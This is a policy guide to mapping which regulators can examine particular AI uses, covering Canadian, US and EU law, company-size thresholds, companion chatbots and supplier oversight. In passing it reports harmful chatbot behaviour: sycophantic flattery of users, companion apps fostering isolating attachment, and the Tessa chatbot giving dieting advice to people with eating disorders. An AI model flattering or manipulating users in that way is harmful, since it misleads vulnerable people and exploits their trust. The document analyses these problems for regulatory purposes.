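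To apply the threshold, the guide tells employers to count people, so a part-time picker counts as one employee, and to include all their locations in Ontario. Officials may treat related companies as one employer, which limits how much a firm can gain by splitting itself up. But a temporary help agency's workers count towards the agency's total, not the client's, so a warehouse with 20 employees of its own and 60 agency pickers is below the threshold. The agency needs its own policy, but that policy only has to describe the agency's monitoring.

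The date of the headcount also matters. A warehouse that has 20 employees on January 1 and hires 40 more for the autumn rush does not need a policy that year. If enough of them are still employed the following January 1, the employer has until March 1 to write one. A matrix that listed the firm as having 60 employees would score it wrongly for several months.

If the warehouse had a union, every row of the table would change. Arbitrators only loosely fit the definition of an oversight body, since the employer and the union usually choose them and they act only on a grievance. They belong in the table because Ontario law requires every collective agreement to provide for arbitration, and because they can demand evidence and overturn an employer's rule. In 2013 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an arbitration board that had struck down random alcohol tests at a New Brunswick paper mill. The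 board had found too little evidence of a drinking problem to justify the intrusion. A union could use the same reasoning against a camera-based score. But any ruling would bind only that employer and union, so unionised and non-unionised warehouses need separate rows.

### The same software in Quebec and in a bank

If the retailer moved its warehouse across the river from Ottawa to Gatineau, Quebec, the matrix would change even though the software and the work stayed the same. Quebec counterparts would replace Ontario's bodies in the table. Quebec's privacy regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, enforces a law that covers private employers of every size, and it would score 2 in all four rows for both the firm of 20 and the firm of 60.

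Quebec law also requires an employer that makes a decision about the worker by fully automated means to tell her so. If she asks, the employer must explain the main factors behind the decision and let her comment to a member of staff who can review it, so she could tell that person about the conveyor. These duties do not apply if a supervisor makes the final decision, even on the basis of the score, but the regulator may still examine whether the employer needed to collect the data.

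Replacing the retailer with a bank changes the table differently. A bank in Toronto is federally regulated, so the federal privacy commissioner scores 2 for its employees, with the note "cannot issue orders". Ontario's employment standards officers score 0, because the province's employment standards law does not apply to such employers. Federal labour officials and the Canadian Human Rights Commission replace Ontario's inspectors and tribunal.

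Both moves would also help with the dismissal. A Quebec worker with two years' service can contest an unjust dismissal before a tribunal, which may give them their job back. A bank employee below management level can do the same after one year. Ontario has no general equivalent for non-union workers.

Press coverage of a real bank shows how easy it is to get these columns wrong. The Next Web's *Canadian workers have few defences against workplace surveillance* describes a plan that Reuters first reported. Toronto-Dominion Bank (TD) told staff in its financial-crimes and risk departments that a tool called WorkiQ would track their time across browsers, messaging, meeting apps and other software. The bank had also planned to collect mouse movements and keystrokes to train AI, but scaled this back after weeks of objections from staff.

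According to the article, PIPEDA does not apply to provincially regulated employers in Ontario, "where much of the financial sector sits". The article is right about provincially regulated employers, but TD, as a bank, is a federal business. The article then describes Ontario's monitoring policy rule, which TD's staff cannot use. Someone relying on the article to make the list would probably score the federal commissioner 0 and Ontario's employment standards officers 1, when the correct scores are 2 and 0.

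The article's broader point, that the staff have little leverage to refuse, is closer to the truth. PIPEDA lets a federally regulated employer collect and use employees' information without their consent if it needs the information to manage the employment relationship and has told them. TD's staff therefore cannot just refuse, but they can ask the commissioner whether the monitoring is necessary for that purpose. The bank would find it harder to show that it needs keystrokes collected to train an AI system than a record of how staff spend their time.

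Bill C-36, which the government tabled on 15 June 2026, would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules with the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act but keep the limit on which employees are covered. The new law would apply to information that organisations handle in commercial activities, according to *Canada Tables Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026), a client note from the employment law firm Hicks Morley. It would cover information about employees and job applicants only in connection with "a federal work, undertaking or business". The bill was at second reading in the House of Commons in July 2026, according to the Parliament of Canada's page on *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026).

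Employers would also ketheir exception to consent. Lawyers interviewed for HR Reporter's *The most significant change to Canada's private sector privacy legislation* said its wording would stay nearly the same and employers would still have to notify employees. The bill would move private-sector privacy from the present commissioner to a new one, as Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation* notes, so the federal column would name a different commissioner. It would also require organisations to be open about automated decisions that significantly affect people. That duty would cover the retailer's decisions about its customers, but its pickers would still score 0 in the federal column.

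### Checking the scores with test cases

Each score in a matrix is someone's reading of a statute, and the body concerned may read it differently. A letter to one regulator about one use checks only one score. A list-maker can check many at once by sending every regulator the same set of cases and comparing the answers. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national securities regulators, did this in 2018 for *crypto-assets*, digital tokens such as Bitcoin that people hold and transfer through a shared electronic ledger.

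Companies were raising money by selling new tokens to the public, and it was unclear which laws applied. Much depended on whether a token was a "financial instrument", an EU category that includes shares, bonds and units in investment funds. If it was, securities regulators had jurisdiction and a full set of rules applied. Otherwise, financial law usually gave the buyer no protection.

ESMA chose six real tokens and gave national regulators the documents their issuers had published. ESMA's *Legal qualification of crypto-assets* (2019) reports that regulators from 29 countries replied: every EU member state of the time except Poland, plus Norway and Liechtenstein. ESMA asked them whether each token was a financial instrument, and also asked about separate parts of the legal definition, such as whether the tokens formed a class of securities, whether people could trade them on a capital market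 and whether they were only a means of payment.

| Token | What the buyer received | Regulators' view |
|---|---|---|
| FINOM | Dividends, a say in management and a claim on company assets | Majority: financial instrument |
| Polybius | A share of a planned online bank's profits | Majority: financial instrument |
| Crypterium | A share of transaction revenue, and a way to pay the service's fees | Divided, with no majority for financial instrument |
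| PAquarium | A share of a planned aquarium's profits and a vote on its location | Majority: financial instrument |
| Filecoin | Access to unused computer storage | None thought it a financial instrument |
| AlchemyBite | A token backed by other crypto-assets | Majority: financial instrument, as a unit in a fund |

The majorities were often narrow. Fourteen regulators considered FINOM equivalent to a share and nine did not, even though it paid dividends. Sixteen considered AlchemyBite a fund unit, and the rest said no, gave an unclear answer or did not answer. All were applying the same EU directive, but each country had written it into national law differently. Three countries, for instance, required an entry in an official register before something could count as a security, which excluded any token that their law did not already name. Other regulators looked at what the token did, whatever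 its legal form.

A buyer of the same token could therefore be inside a regulator's jurisdiction in one country and outside it in the next. A single "securities regulator" column in an EU matrix would have hidden this disagreement, so each country's authority needs its own column, as does each national authority that will supervise AI.

National law did little to fill the gap. For each token, 24 to 27 of the regulators did not think their country's additional rules would cover it. Filecoin's row would have been almost all zeros, at least for financial regulators.

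ESMA deliberately left out of its survey tokens that serve purely as a means of payment, such as Bitcoin, because they were unlikely to be financial instruments. Bitcoin alone made up about half of the market's value. Excluding these tokens was reasonable for a survey about one legal category, but it would be a mistake in a search for gaps, where the uses that seem certain to fall outside the law are the ones most worth including.

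In January 2019 ESMA used the answers to advise the EU's lawmakers. Its advice, *Initial Coin Offerings and Crypto-Assets* (2019), distinguishes two problems. First, the rules applied to tokens that were financial instruments but did not always fit them. It was unclear, for example, whether a company that held customers' passwords to their tokens was providing a safekeeping service, or who should be held responsible for a trading platform that ran on software with no operator. Second, financial law did not protect buyers of tokens that were not financial instruments, which ESMA thought made up most of the 2,000 or more in existence. Buyers might not notice the lack of protection, because the same platform could list both kinds.

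For the second problem, ESMA told lawmakers they could create special rules for these tokens or do nothing. It recommended special rules, but advised limiting them mainly to warning buyers about the risks, because a fuller system might make crypto-assets look respectable and encourage more people to buy them.

The EU went further than that advice. The European Commission proposed a law in September 2020, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *European crypto-assets regulation (MiCA)*, and the EU adopted it in May 2023. Companies that provide crypto-asset services now need authorisation from a national authority, and they must keep customers' assets separate from their own and have a complaints procedure. The opening paragraphs of the law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1114* (2023), give the reason for it, which is that no EU rules except those against money laundering applied to services such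 as trading platforms for these tokens.

To close the gap, the lawmakers left tokens that are financial instruments under the existing rules and defined "crypto-asset" as widely as possible to catch the rest, so a token that falls outside one law should fall under the other. They exempted some tokens, such as unique digital artworks and loyalty points that customers can redeem only with the issuer. They also instructed ESMA to write guidelines on which tokens are financial instruments, since the 2018 answers had shown that regulators would otherwise draw the line in different places.

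The EU gave existing companies time to adapt. The last transitional period ended on 1 July 2026, about eight years after the survey. Any company serving EU clients without a licence has been in breach of EU law since then, according to ESMA's *Statement on the End of Transitional Periods under MiCA* (2026).

The same method would work for workplace AI in Canada. A researcher could write up the conveyor case, a similar case at a bank, and a case in which the score penalises workers with a disability. The researcher would send all three to every privacy, labour and human rights body in the country and ask each body the same questions, including which part of its mandate it relied on. The bank and disability cases would be controls, because at least one regulator ought to accept each of them. If the federal privacy commissioner's office declined the bank case, either the matrix or the description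 of the case would be wrong.

Non-replies should be recorded separately from "no" answers. ESMA combined the two in one of its totals and warned that this might bias the figure towards "no". A researcher would get fewer replies than ESMA, which works with these regulators routinely. Even if every body replied, the answers would show only how the bodies interpret their own powers, and a court could later disagree.

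### Why counting documents does not show jurisdiction

Collecting government documents about AI and checking which subjects get little coverage is a faster way to look for gaps than sending out test cases. Two studies from 2026 show what this method can and cannot find.

In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) collected 684 US federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including laws, proposed laws and executive orders. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had classified each document by which of 14 economic sectors and 24 kinds of AI risk it covered, and in how much detail. The researchers compared these classifications with a survey in which 272 experts had rated, over three rounds, how vulnerable each sector was to each risk.

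For every pair of sector and risk, they calculated a divergence:

divergence = (expert rating − 1) ÷ 4 − share of the risk's documents that mention the sector

The first part of the formula converts the experts' ratings from a scale of 1 to 5 to a scale of 0 to 1. For example, the experts rated the finance and insurance sector "extremely vulnerable" to fraud and scams, or 5, which becomes 1. Only 20% of the documents that deal with fraud mention finance, so the divergence is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The researchers then combined each sector's 24 divergences into one score, giving extra weight to large divergences.

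Finance and insurance had the largest score. The experts' median rating for the sector was "extremely vulnerable" in 17 of the 24 risk areas, yet under 30% of the documents in any broad group of risks mention the sector. Of the 93 documents that mention finance, 36 describe specific measures in some detail. Public administration appears in 392 documents, although the experts considered it less vulnerable to most risks.

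Hung and colleagues warn against concluding from these figures that American banks and insurers use AI with little supervision. They write that their scores do not amount to "a demonstrated absence or failure of regulation". The archive they used generally leaves out laws that apply to AI without being about it, and finance is among the most heavily regulated sectors. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, for example, prohibits lenders from discriminating by race or sex, whether a loan officer or an algorithm makes the decision. The study also excludes state law, although state departments regulate most insurance policies.

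The count can also overstate oversight. The 684 documents include bills that never became law, and a narrow provision counts as much as a major executive order. A sector could appear in hundreds of documents, none of which gives a regulator the power to inspect a company.

The Canadian example shows the same problem on a smaller scale. The federal commissioner scores a 2 for the bank's software because of PIPEDA. An archive like this one would probably leave PIPEDA out because it is not an AI law, and a search for "artificial intelligence" would not find it.

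Document counts are still useful for deciding which rows to fill in first. The researchers describe their comparison as a way to find subjects that need further investigation. Only 36 of the 684 documents mention the risk that AI will increase inequality or make jobs worse, and seven of those cover it in detail. Anyone mapping oversight of American warehouses could take this as a reason to start with worker scoring. They would then have to read the labour, privacy and safety statutes to find out whether there is a gap.

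Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, came closer to measuring jurisdiction. They studied rules for general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no developer of the most advanced models. They recorded the legal force of individual provisions, the single rules within a document, instead of counting documents. They sorted the provisions into four areas: assessing serious risks, testing models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. When they confirmed that a jurisdiction had no rule in an area, they recorded that as a result too.

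Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to have their models evaluated, and almost none of the bodies set up to evaluate models had the power to act on what they found.

In a coverage matrix, a voluntary code scores 0 however detailed it is, because it gives no public body the power to examine a company that ignores it. A testing institute that depends on companies' cooperation also scores 0. Scoring this way would remove many of the entries that make these 20 jurisdictions look well covered.

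The study by Schwab and colleagues gives a strong reason to begin with older statutes. Four in five of the bodies that the researchers identified have mandates that predate general-purpose AI, and three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define the term. A list based only on new AI laws would miss many of the bodies that already have power over AI. The study cannot replace a matrix of uses, however, because it is organized by jurisdiction and covers rules aimed at general-purpose models. It would not reveal, for example, whether anybody may examine a scoring tool in a warehouse.

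## Private-sector uses outside a law's reach or below its threshold

Legislators often limit a law to larger organisations or riskier systems, and many private uses that nobody oversees fall just outside these limits. Ontario's 25-employee threshold affected only whether the warehouse worker received a document, but other thresholds decide whether any public body may examine the use at all.

### Testing a threshold

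The way to test whether a threshold creates a gap is to take a use that the law covers, move it just below the threshold without changing anything else, and score every body in the row again. The threshold creates a gap if some body could examine the use above it but the new scores leave the use uncovered.

Whoever compiles the list also has to know what the law counts and over what period. US federal law against employment discrimination covers employers with 15 or more employees in at least 20 weeks of the current or previous year. A beach hotel with 60 staff for 16 weeks each summer and ten for the rest of the year falls below that threshold, although it hires more people every year than many employers the law covers.

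### The size of the employer

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, covers employers with 15 or more employees, as does the Americans with Disabilities Act. The federal age discrimination law covers employers with 20 or more. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces all three laws and can demand an employer's records.

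Suppose a small accounting firm uses AI to rank job applicants from their CVs. If the firm has 15 employees, the EEOC has jurisdiction and scores 1, because it may examine only discrimination. If the firm has 14, the EEOC scores 0, and the other scores in the row depend on the state.

| State | Where the state's law starts | EEOC, 15 staff | EEOC, 14 staff | State agency, 14 staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
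| Mississippi | No general law for private employers | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Florida | 15 employees | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| California | 5 employees | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Illinois | 1 employee | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A small firm in Illinois has more duties than a large firm has under federal law. Since January 2026, the state has prohibited employers from using AI in hiring in a way that has a discriminatory effect, and has required them to tell applicants about its use. Florida's law copies the federal threshold, so it doesn't help people at firms just below it. Some American counties and cities have discrimination ordinances with lower thresholds, so each row should include the county and city as well as the state.

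A rejected applicant in Mississippi can still use one federal law, Section 1981, which dates from 1866 and prohibits race discrimination in contracts, including employment contracts, by employers of any size. But no agency investigates these claims, so the applicant has to sue and prove that the employer intended to discriminate. An employer may have no such intent when its software rejects more Black applicants because of a pattern in old hiring data. The 14-person Mississippi firm's use of such software is therefore a gap in oversight.

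The rule in the row for 15 employees has a different weakness. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about unintended discriminatory effects, the kind hiring software is most likely to produce. The rule that covers the applicant to the larger firm may therefore go unenforced, and a lower threshold would not help her.

### The size of the developer

Three American states have laws on the most powerful AI models, and whether each law applies depends on the developer's revenue and the computing used in training. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

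California's law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The fullest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to those that, with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers above the computing threshold must still publish information about new models and report serious safety incidents, but these duties are harder to enforce because the law's civil penalties are aimed at the large developers.

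The EU sets a lower threshold. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market, if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission.

A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is at 90% of the threshold in California's SB 53 and nine times the EU's. If a company that earns $5 billion a year trains such a model and sells it in both places, the European Commission may examine the company's safety testing, but SB 53 does not apply to it.

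The EU's threshold is also more flexible than California's. In the EU, the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as one that does, based on factors such as how many people use it. California's law gives no one that power. A state department can only recommend that legislators update the definitions.

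Legislators like computing as a measure because a developer knows the figure before the model is finished and cannot easily dispute it. But it is a poor measure of danger, because a developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers and get much of the larger model's ability with far less computing.

Developers above these thresholds also face limited oversight, because the state laws deal with catastrophic harm. In California, that means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer well above every threshold would still not be accountable under SB 53 for how its model ranks job applicants.

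### The level of risk

The AI Act's threshold is risk. A system can be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, managing workers, schooling, credit and policing, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift.

Article 6(3) lets some systems on the list out. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025), a listed system escapes if it is intended to do one or more of the following:

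- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment on the list.

The reason is that such systems may not materially influence a decision, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 53* explains. Its examples include software that finds duplicates among many applications and software that checks whether a teacher has departed from her usual grading pattern.

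A system cannot use the exception if it profiles people, which means processing personal data automatically to evaluate them, for instance on their performance at work. The accounting firm's ranking tool and the warehouse score both do this, so neither could use the exception. A tool that only flags applications with missing documents probably could. A tool that summarizes each CV for a recruiter is harder to classify. The provider might call it preparatory, but how the summary describes a career break could decide who gets an interview.

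The provider first decides whether its system is high-risk, without needing anyone's approval. The European Commission's *Article 6* requires the provider to write down its assessment before selling the system, register the system, and give the assessment to national authorities if they ask. Under Article 80, an authority that has good reason to doubt the assessment can examine the system, order the provider to comply, and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* also warns that misclassification can bring penalties.

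The authority scores 2 on whether the provider judged correctly, and the exception is not strictly a gap. But an authority needs a reason to look, and the EU database where it could find such systems does not exist yet. If the provider judged correctly, the high-risk duties do not apply, although data protection authorities can still examine any use of personal data.

The Commission was supposed to explain by 2 February 2026 how to apply these rules. It published three sets of draft guidelines on 19 May, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). The set on listed systems includes examples of high-risk systems, systems that are not high-risk, and listed systems that fall under the exception.

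The amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left the four conditions unchanged but narrowed the high-risk class for products. An AI system used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency, performance or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, software that shortens waiting times by predicting where a lift will be called next would normally not count as a safety component, but software that detects a person between the closing doors would.

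Products that need an outside safety check only for other reasons, such as radio interference, were also removed from the high-risk class. These provisions apply from 2 August 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

The lawmakers also moved machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime and into the EU's machinery law. To "avoid a legal gap", they told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. A map of AI oversight should note that coverage of factory machines depends on rules the Commission has not yet adopted.

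### Limits by type of organisation

Some laws exclude certain kinds of organisation, whatever their size. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the broadest consumer protection power in the United States and can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries. Its statute excludes banks, federal credit unions, airlines, telephone companies when they act as common carriers, and some meat and livestock businesses. It also covers only corporations that operate for their own profit or that of their members, which leaves out most genuine charities.

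Most of these exclusions cover organizations that another regulator oversees. Bank supervisors can examine a bank's chatbot, and the Department of Transportation can examine an airline's. Charities have no other federal consumer regulator, so the list-maker has to turn to the states. Canada's federal political parties are in a similar position under PIPEDA.

American health privacy law also depends on who holds the information. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers health insurers, the clearinghouses that process claims, health-care providers that bill electronically, and companies that handle records for any of them. It normally protects a psychologist's notes on a patient's panic attacks, but it usually does not apply when the patient describes those attacks to an app she downloaded herself.

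### A companion app and the American bodies

A hypothetical company with 12 employees sells an app whose AI character remembers earlier conversations and acts as a friend. The app has 50,000 American subscribers, some of them teenagers, and runs on a language model that the company rents from a larger developer. The company does not claim that the app treats any illness.

The Department of Health and Human Services, which enforces HIPAA, scores 0 because the company is neither a health-care provider nor working for one. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software whose maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. In 2016 Congress excluded software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle, so the FDA also scores 0.

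The FTC scores 2. It can demand documents, and in September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots. In 2023 it obtained $7.8 million from BetterHelp, an online counselling service that had shared users' health information with advertisers after promising to keep it private. Its enforcement power is therefore tested for broken privacy promises. It is much less settled whether encouraging a lonely teenager to depend on a chatbot is an "unfair" practice, and the cell should include a note about this.

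State attorneys general enforce similar consumer laws and also score 2. Some states have gone further. New York requires companion apps to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts, and its attorney general can seek penalties. California has a comparable law that lets injured users sue. Neither law exempts companies with few users.

Small changes to the example move the scores:

| AI use | FTC | Health department (HIPAA) | FDA | State attorney general |
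|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app, no health claims | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| The same app, sold as a treatment for depression | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A therapy app that a clinic gives its patients | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A support chatbot that a charity builds and runs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 or 2, by state |

The second row differs from the first only in what the company claims, so a company can avoid the FDA by changing its advertising while its users keep talking to the app about depression. Even in the second row, the FDA has said it does not intend to enforce its rules against some low-risk apps that help psychiatric patients practise coping skills. Illinois has partly closed this gap. Since August 2025 it has prohibited companies from offering therapy by AI, and its professional licensing department can impose fines.

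The fourth row is the weakest. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, took down a chatbot called Tessa after users reported that it was giving them dieting advice. The FTC had no clear power over the charity itself, and in some states the consumer law that the attorney general enforces only partly covers charities.

### What Canada's Bill C-34 would add

If the same company sold its app in Canada, the federal privacy commissioner could investigate its handling of personal information, because the subscribers are customers. No federal body has a general power to examine how the character treats them. Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which the government introduced in June 2026, would give that power to a new Digital Safety Commission.

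The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) defines a chatbot service partly by whether its AI can simulate "a sustained human-like relationship" over several conversations, including friendship, intimacy or therapeutic support. The company's intentions do not matter, so a general assistant that people use as a confidant could qualify, and the app clearly would.

If a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the app would have to stop the conversation at once and direct her to a crisis service with a human available. The company would have to reduce the risk that the character poses as a human or a licensed therapist, or manipulates the user into an attachment that may cut her off from other people. It would also have to publish a safety plan. The Commission could order changes and impose penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

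The duties apply only to a *regulated* chatbot service, meaning one with at least a "significant number of users". The cabinet would set that number by regulation and has not yet done so. It could also designate a smaller service if satisfied that the service posed a significant risk of harm to individuals in Canada. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) concludes that the scope of the duties is largely unknown for now.

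The app's row for the Commission should therefore have two scores, 2 above the user threshold and 0 below it. Designation is a sensible way to cover small apps, but the bill makes it hard to use. The Commission can require any chatbot company to supply information showing whether it has enough users to be regulated. The public can make submissions about the conduct of regulated services, but a small app isn't one until it is designated. The cabinet would probably have to learn about a dangerous small app from the press, a coroner or the Commission's own research.

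People would also have weaker rights over chatbots than over social media. According to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), they could file complaints about sexual content on a social media service and seek an order to remove it, but could only make submissions about a chatbot.

The definition has two more limits. It covers AI that a company offers through a publicly accessible website or application, so a talking toy with its own built-in software might fall outside it. The cabinet could also exempt AI that serves only a purpose named in regulations. That could be reasonable for a shop's customer service bot, but a broad exemption for "wellness", for example, would exclude many of the apps that most need examining. The blogger arcanistzed, in *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, criticises the chatbot provisions as too narrow and too vague.

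Regulation could close some other gaps too. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, said in rdnewsnow's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (2026) that Ottawa will have to do more about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with users. The bill's list of harmful behaviours omits sycophancy, but regulations could add it.

As of December 2026 the Commission scores 0 for every chatbot, because the bill has not passed. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and was to turn to amendments in the new year. According to Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026), one MP told the House that, by the government's own estimates, the regulator would probably need 12 to 18 months or more to start work. DLA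 Piper notes that Bill C-36, the privacy bill, would also make the Commission responsible for private-sector privacy, but can take effect only if C-34 does. If both pass, the Commission could examine the app's data practices at any size, but its treatment of users only above the threshold.

### What the EU rules would add

The AI Act's high-risk list does not include companion apps. It does include emotion recognition from biometric data, so an app that infers a user's emotions from her voice could be covered, but one that infers them only from her typed messages would not be. An app sold as a medical treatment could be high-risk as a medical device.

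Below that level, the Act still requires the company to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. It also prohibits systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting their age or disability. Neither rule has a size threshold, so the 12-person company would have to obey both.

Who examines the app would depend on who made the model. The 2026 amendments gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive power over most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. The AI Office would therefore supervise a companion launched by the larger developer itself, but a national authority would supervise the small company's app because that company rents its model. Under the same regulation, when a national authority asks the AI Office to act, the Office should say within four months whether it will.

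Data protection law has had the most practical effect so far. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind the companion app Replika to stop using Italians' data, and in 2025 it fined the company €5 million. The authority acted under the General Data Protection Regulation, a general law that does not mention companion apps and applies to companies of every size.

### The case for thresholds

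Compliance often costs small and large firms a similar amount. A $50,000 annual audit would take 5% of revenue at a company with $1 million in revenue and 0.01% at one with $500 million. Without a threshold, a law meant to restrain large companies could leave them with fewer small competitors.

Regulators also have limited staff. Canada's Digital Safety Commission would have three to five members, and if it had to read a safety plan from every hobbyist with a chatbot, it would have less time for the services that millions of people use. If a regulator were responsible for far more services than it had time to oversee, the rules meant to close the gap would go unenforced.

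These arguments are strong when the harm grows with the size of the organisation, as it does with a factory's pollution. They are weaker for software, because many small organisations can use the same product. If 5,000 firms with 12 employees each bought the same ranking tool, it would filter applicants for 60,000 jobs, and the EEOC could not examine any of those employers. The EEOC could examine a single employer with 60,000 staff that used the tool, although a flaw in it would harm about as many applicants in either case.

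Counting a product's users, as Bill C-34 does, solves part of this problem because it would cover a company with few employees and a popular app. But 40 companion apps with 50,000 users each, all built on the same rented model, would have two million users in total, and any threshold above 50,000 would miss all 40 apps.

Legislators can also keep small firms inside the law but with lighter requirements. The EU does this for most of the AI Act. Its 2026 amendments extended several concessions, including simpler technical documents, to companies with fewer than 750 employees, within limits on turnover or assets, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The maximum fines for these companies are also lower, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). They still have to comply, and an authority that hears that one of their products is dangerous can demand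 the company's documents without first checking its size.

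## AI systems run by contractors and outside suppliers

An oversight body may have full power over an organisation and still be unable to examine the AI that organisation uses, because another company built and runs the system.

Suppose a regulator suspects that a lender's AI model underrates applicants who change jobs often. The lender can hand over its contract, the rejected applications and the supplier's sales documents. But the supplier has the records needed to check this, such as the training data, the test results and the log of changes to the model. The lender may never have seen them, and the supplier may refuse to release them because they are trade secrets. The regulator can tell the lender to stop using the model, but only the supplier can correct it. If 200 other lenders use the same model, the regulator has to find the fault again at each one.

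The most important of the five questions about a mandate here is whom the body may examine. The list-maker should look in the statute for words such as "service provider" or "contractor", and for a general power to demand information from any person.

### Credit unions and their suppliers

American credit unions are non-profit lenders owned by their more than 143 million members. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) charters and supervises federal credit unions, and insures savings in those and most state-chartered ones. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, compares the NCUA's powers over AI with those of other financial regulators. The NCUA may examine how a credit union manages its suppliers, but not the suppliers' own work. Federal bank regulators may examine certain services that a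 supplier performs for a bank as if the bank performed them on its own premises.

The effect shows up when the same lending model moves from the lender's computers to a supplier's:

| Where the lending model runs | Bank regulator, for a national bank | NCUA, for a federal credit union |
|---|---|---|
| On the lender's own computers | 2 | 2 |
| At an outside supplier | 2 | 1 |

Two federal agencies partly cover the credit union's use of the supplier's model. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has some authority over companies that serve many credit unions, and the FTC can act against a supplier that deceives its customers. But both agencies enforce consumer law, and neither is responsible for checking whether a faulty model could ruin a credit union's finances.

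Most credit unions are in the bottom row of the table because they typically cannot afford to develop AI themselves. NCUA officials told GAO that credit unions use outside companies' models for loan decisions, customer support, risk management and stress testing, which estimates how a lender would fare in a recession.

U.S. Congress' *Examination Parity and Year 2000 Readiness for Financial Institutions Act* (1998) gave the NCUA the missing power, but only until 31 December 2001. The act dealt with the fear that computers would fail when the year changed to 2000. Congress noted in it that thousands of banks and credit unions relied on outside companies for functions such as clearing cheques. Credit unions went on relying on those companies after the power expired.

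GAO recommended in 2003, and again in 2015, that Congress consider restoring the National Credit Union Administration's power to examine credit unions' outside suppliers. Its 2015 audit found that outside services were integral to many credit unions and that a supplier's failings could quickly harm them. Congress had not acted by February 2025, and GAO repeated the recommendation that May.

For the 2025 audit, GAO interviewed officials from seven federal financial regulators. Most said their existing powers were generally sufficient to supervise AI, since financial law applies whether or not a firm uses AI. NCUA officials said theirs were not, partly because the agency lacks power over suppliers. A regulator's opinion of its own powers is weak evidence that they are adequate, and some of the seven were considering new guidance. But the comparison suggests that the NCUA needs wider jurisdiction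 more than a law about AI.

GAO also criticised the NCUA's guidance on managing model risk, which dates from 2016 and covers only models of interest rate risk. The agency can strengthen this guidance without Congress. As of March 2026, the NCUA had published a web page of AI resources, but GAO did not accept this as a substitute for detailed guidance.

The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) can act on some AI problems without authority over suppliers. An NCUA regional director sent one credit union a letter, an informal measure for serious or persistent problems, about an AI programme that approved loans instantly without steps such as checking the borrower's income. The agency could see that problem without the supplier's records, but it would probably need them to find out why a model rejects certain borrowers.

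### The objections to wider power

Credit unions have opposed the change for years. NAFCU (2015), a trade association for federal credit unions, called the power unnecessary because the NCUA could already regulate credit unions and their relationships with suppliers. The NCUA can regulate those relationships, but a credit union cannot give an examiner records it has never received.

The Credit Union Connection's *AI in Credit Unions*, an opinion piece in a trade publication, makes a better argument, that new examinations of suppliers would duplicate work because the NCUA can already see other regulators' findings. It adds that the agency would have to hire experts at the expense of credit unions, whose fees fund its budget. The article also questions whether the agency, with one board member and a much smaller staff, could write the more tailored AI guidance that credit unions need.

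If the NCUA examined a supplier that serves both banks and credit unions, it would duplicate the bank regulators' work. Its lack of power to examine suppliers matters most for companies that serve only credit unions, because there may be no bank regulator's report on them for it to read. Congress could limit the duplication by giving the NCUA power over only those companies and requiring the bank regulators to share their reports on the rest.

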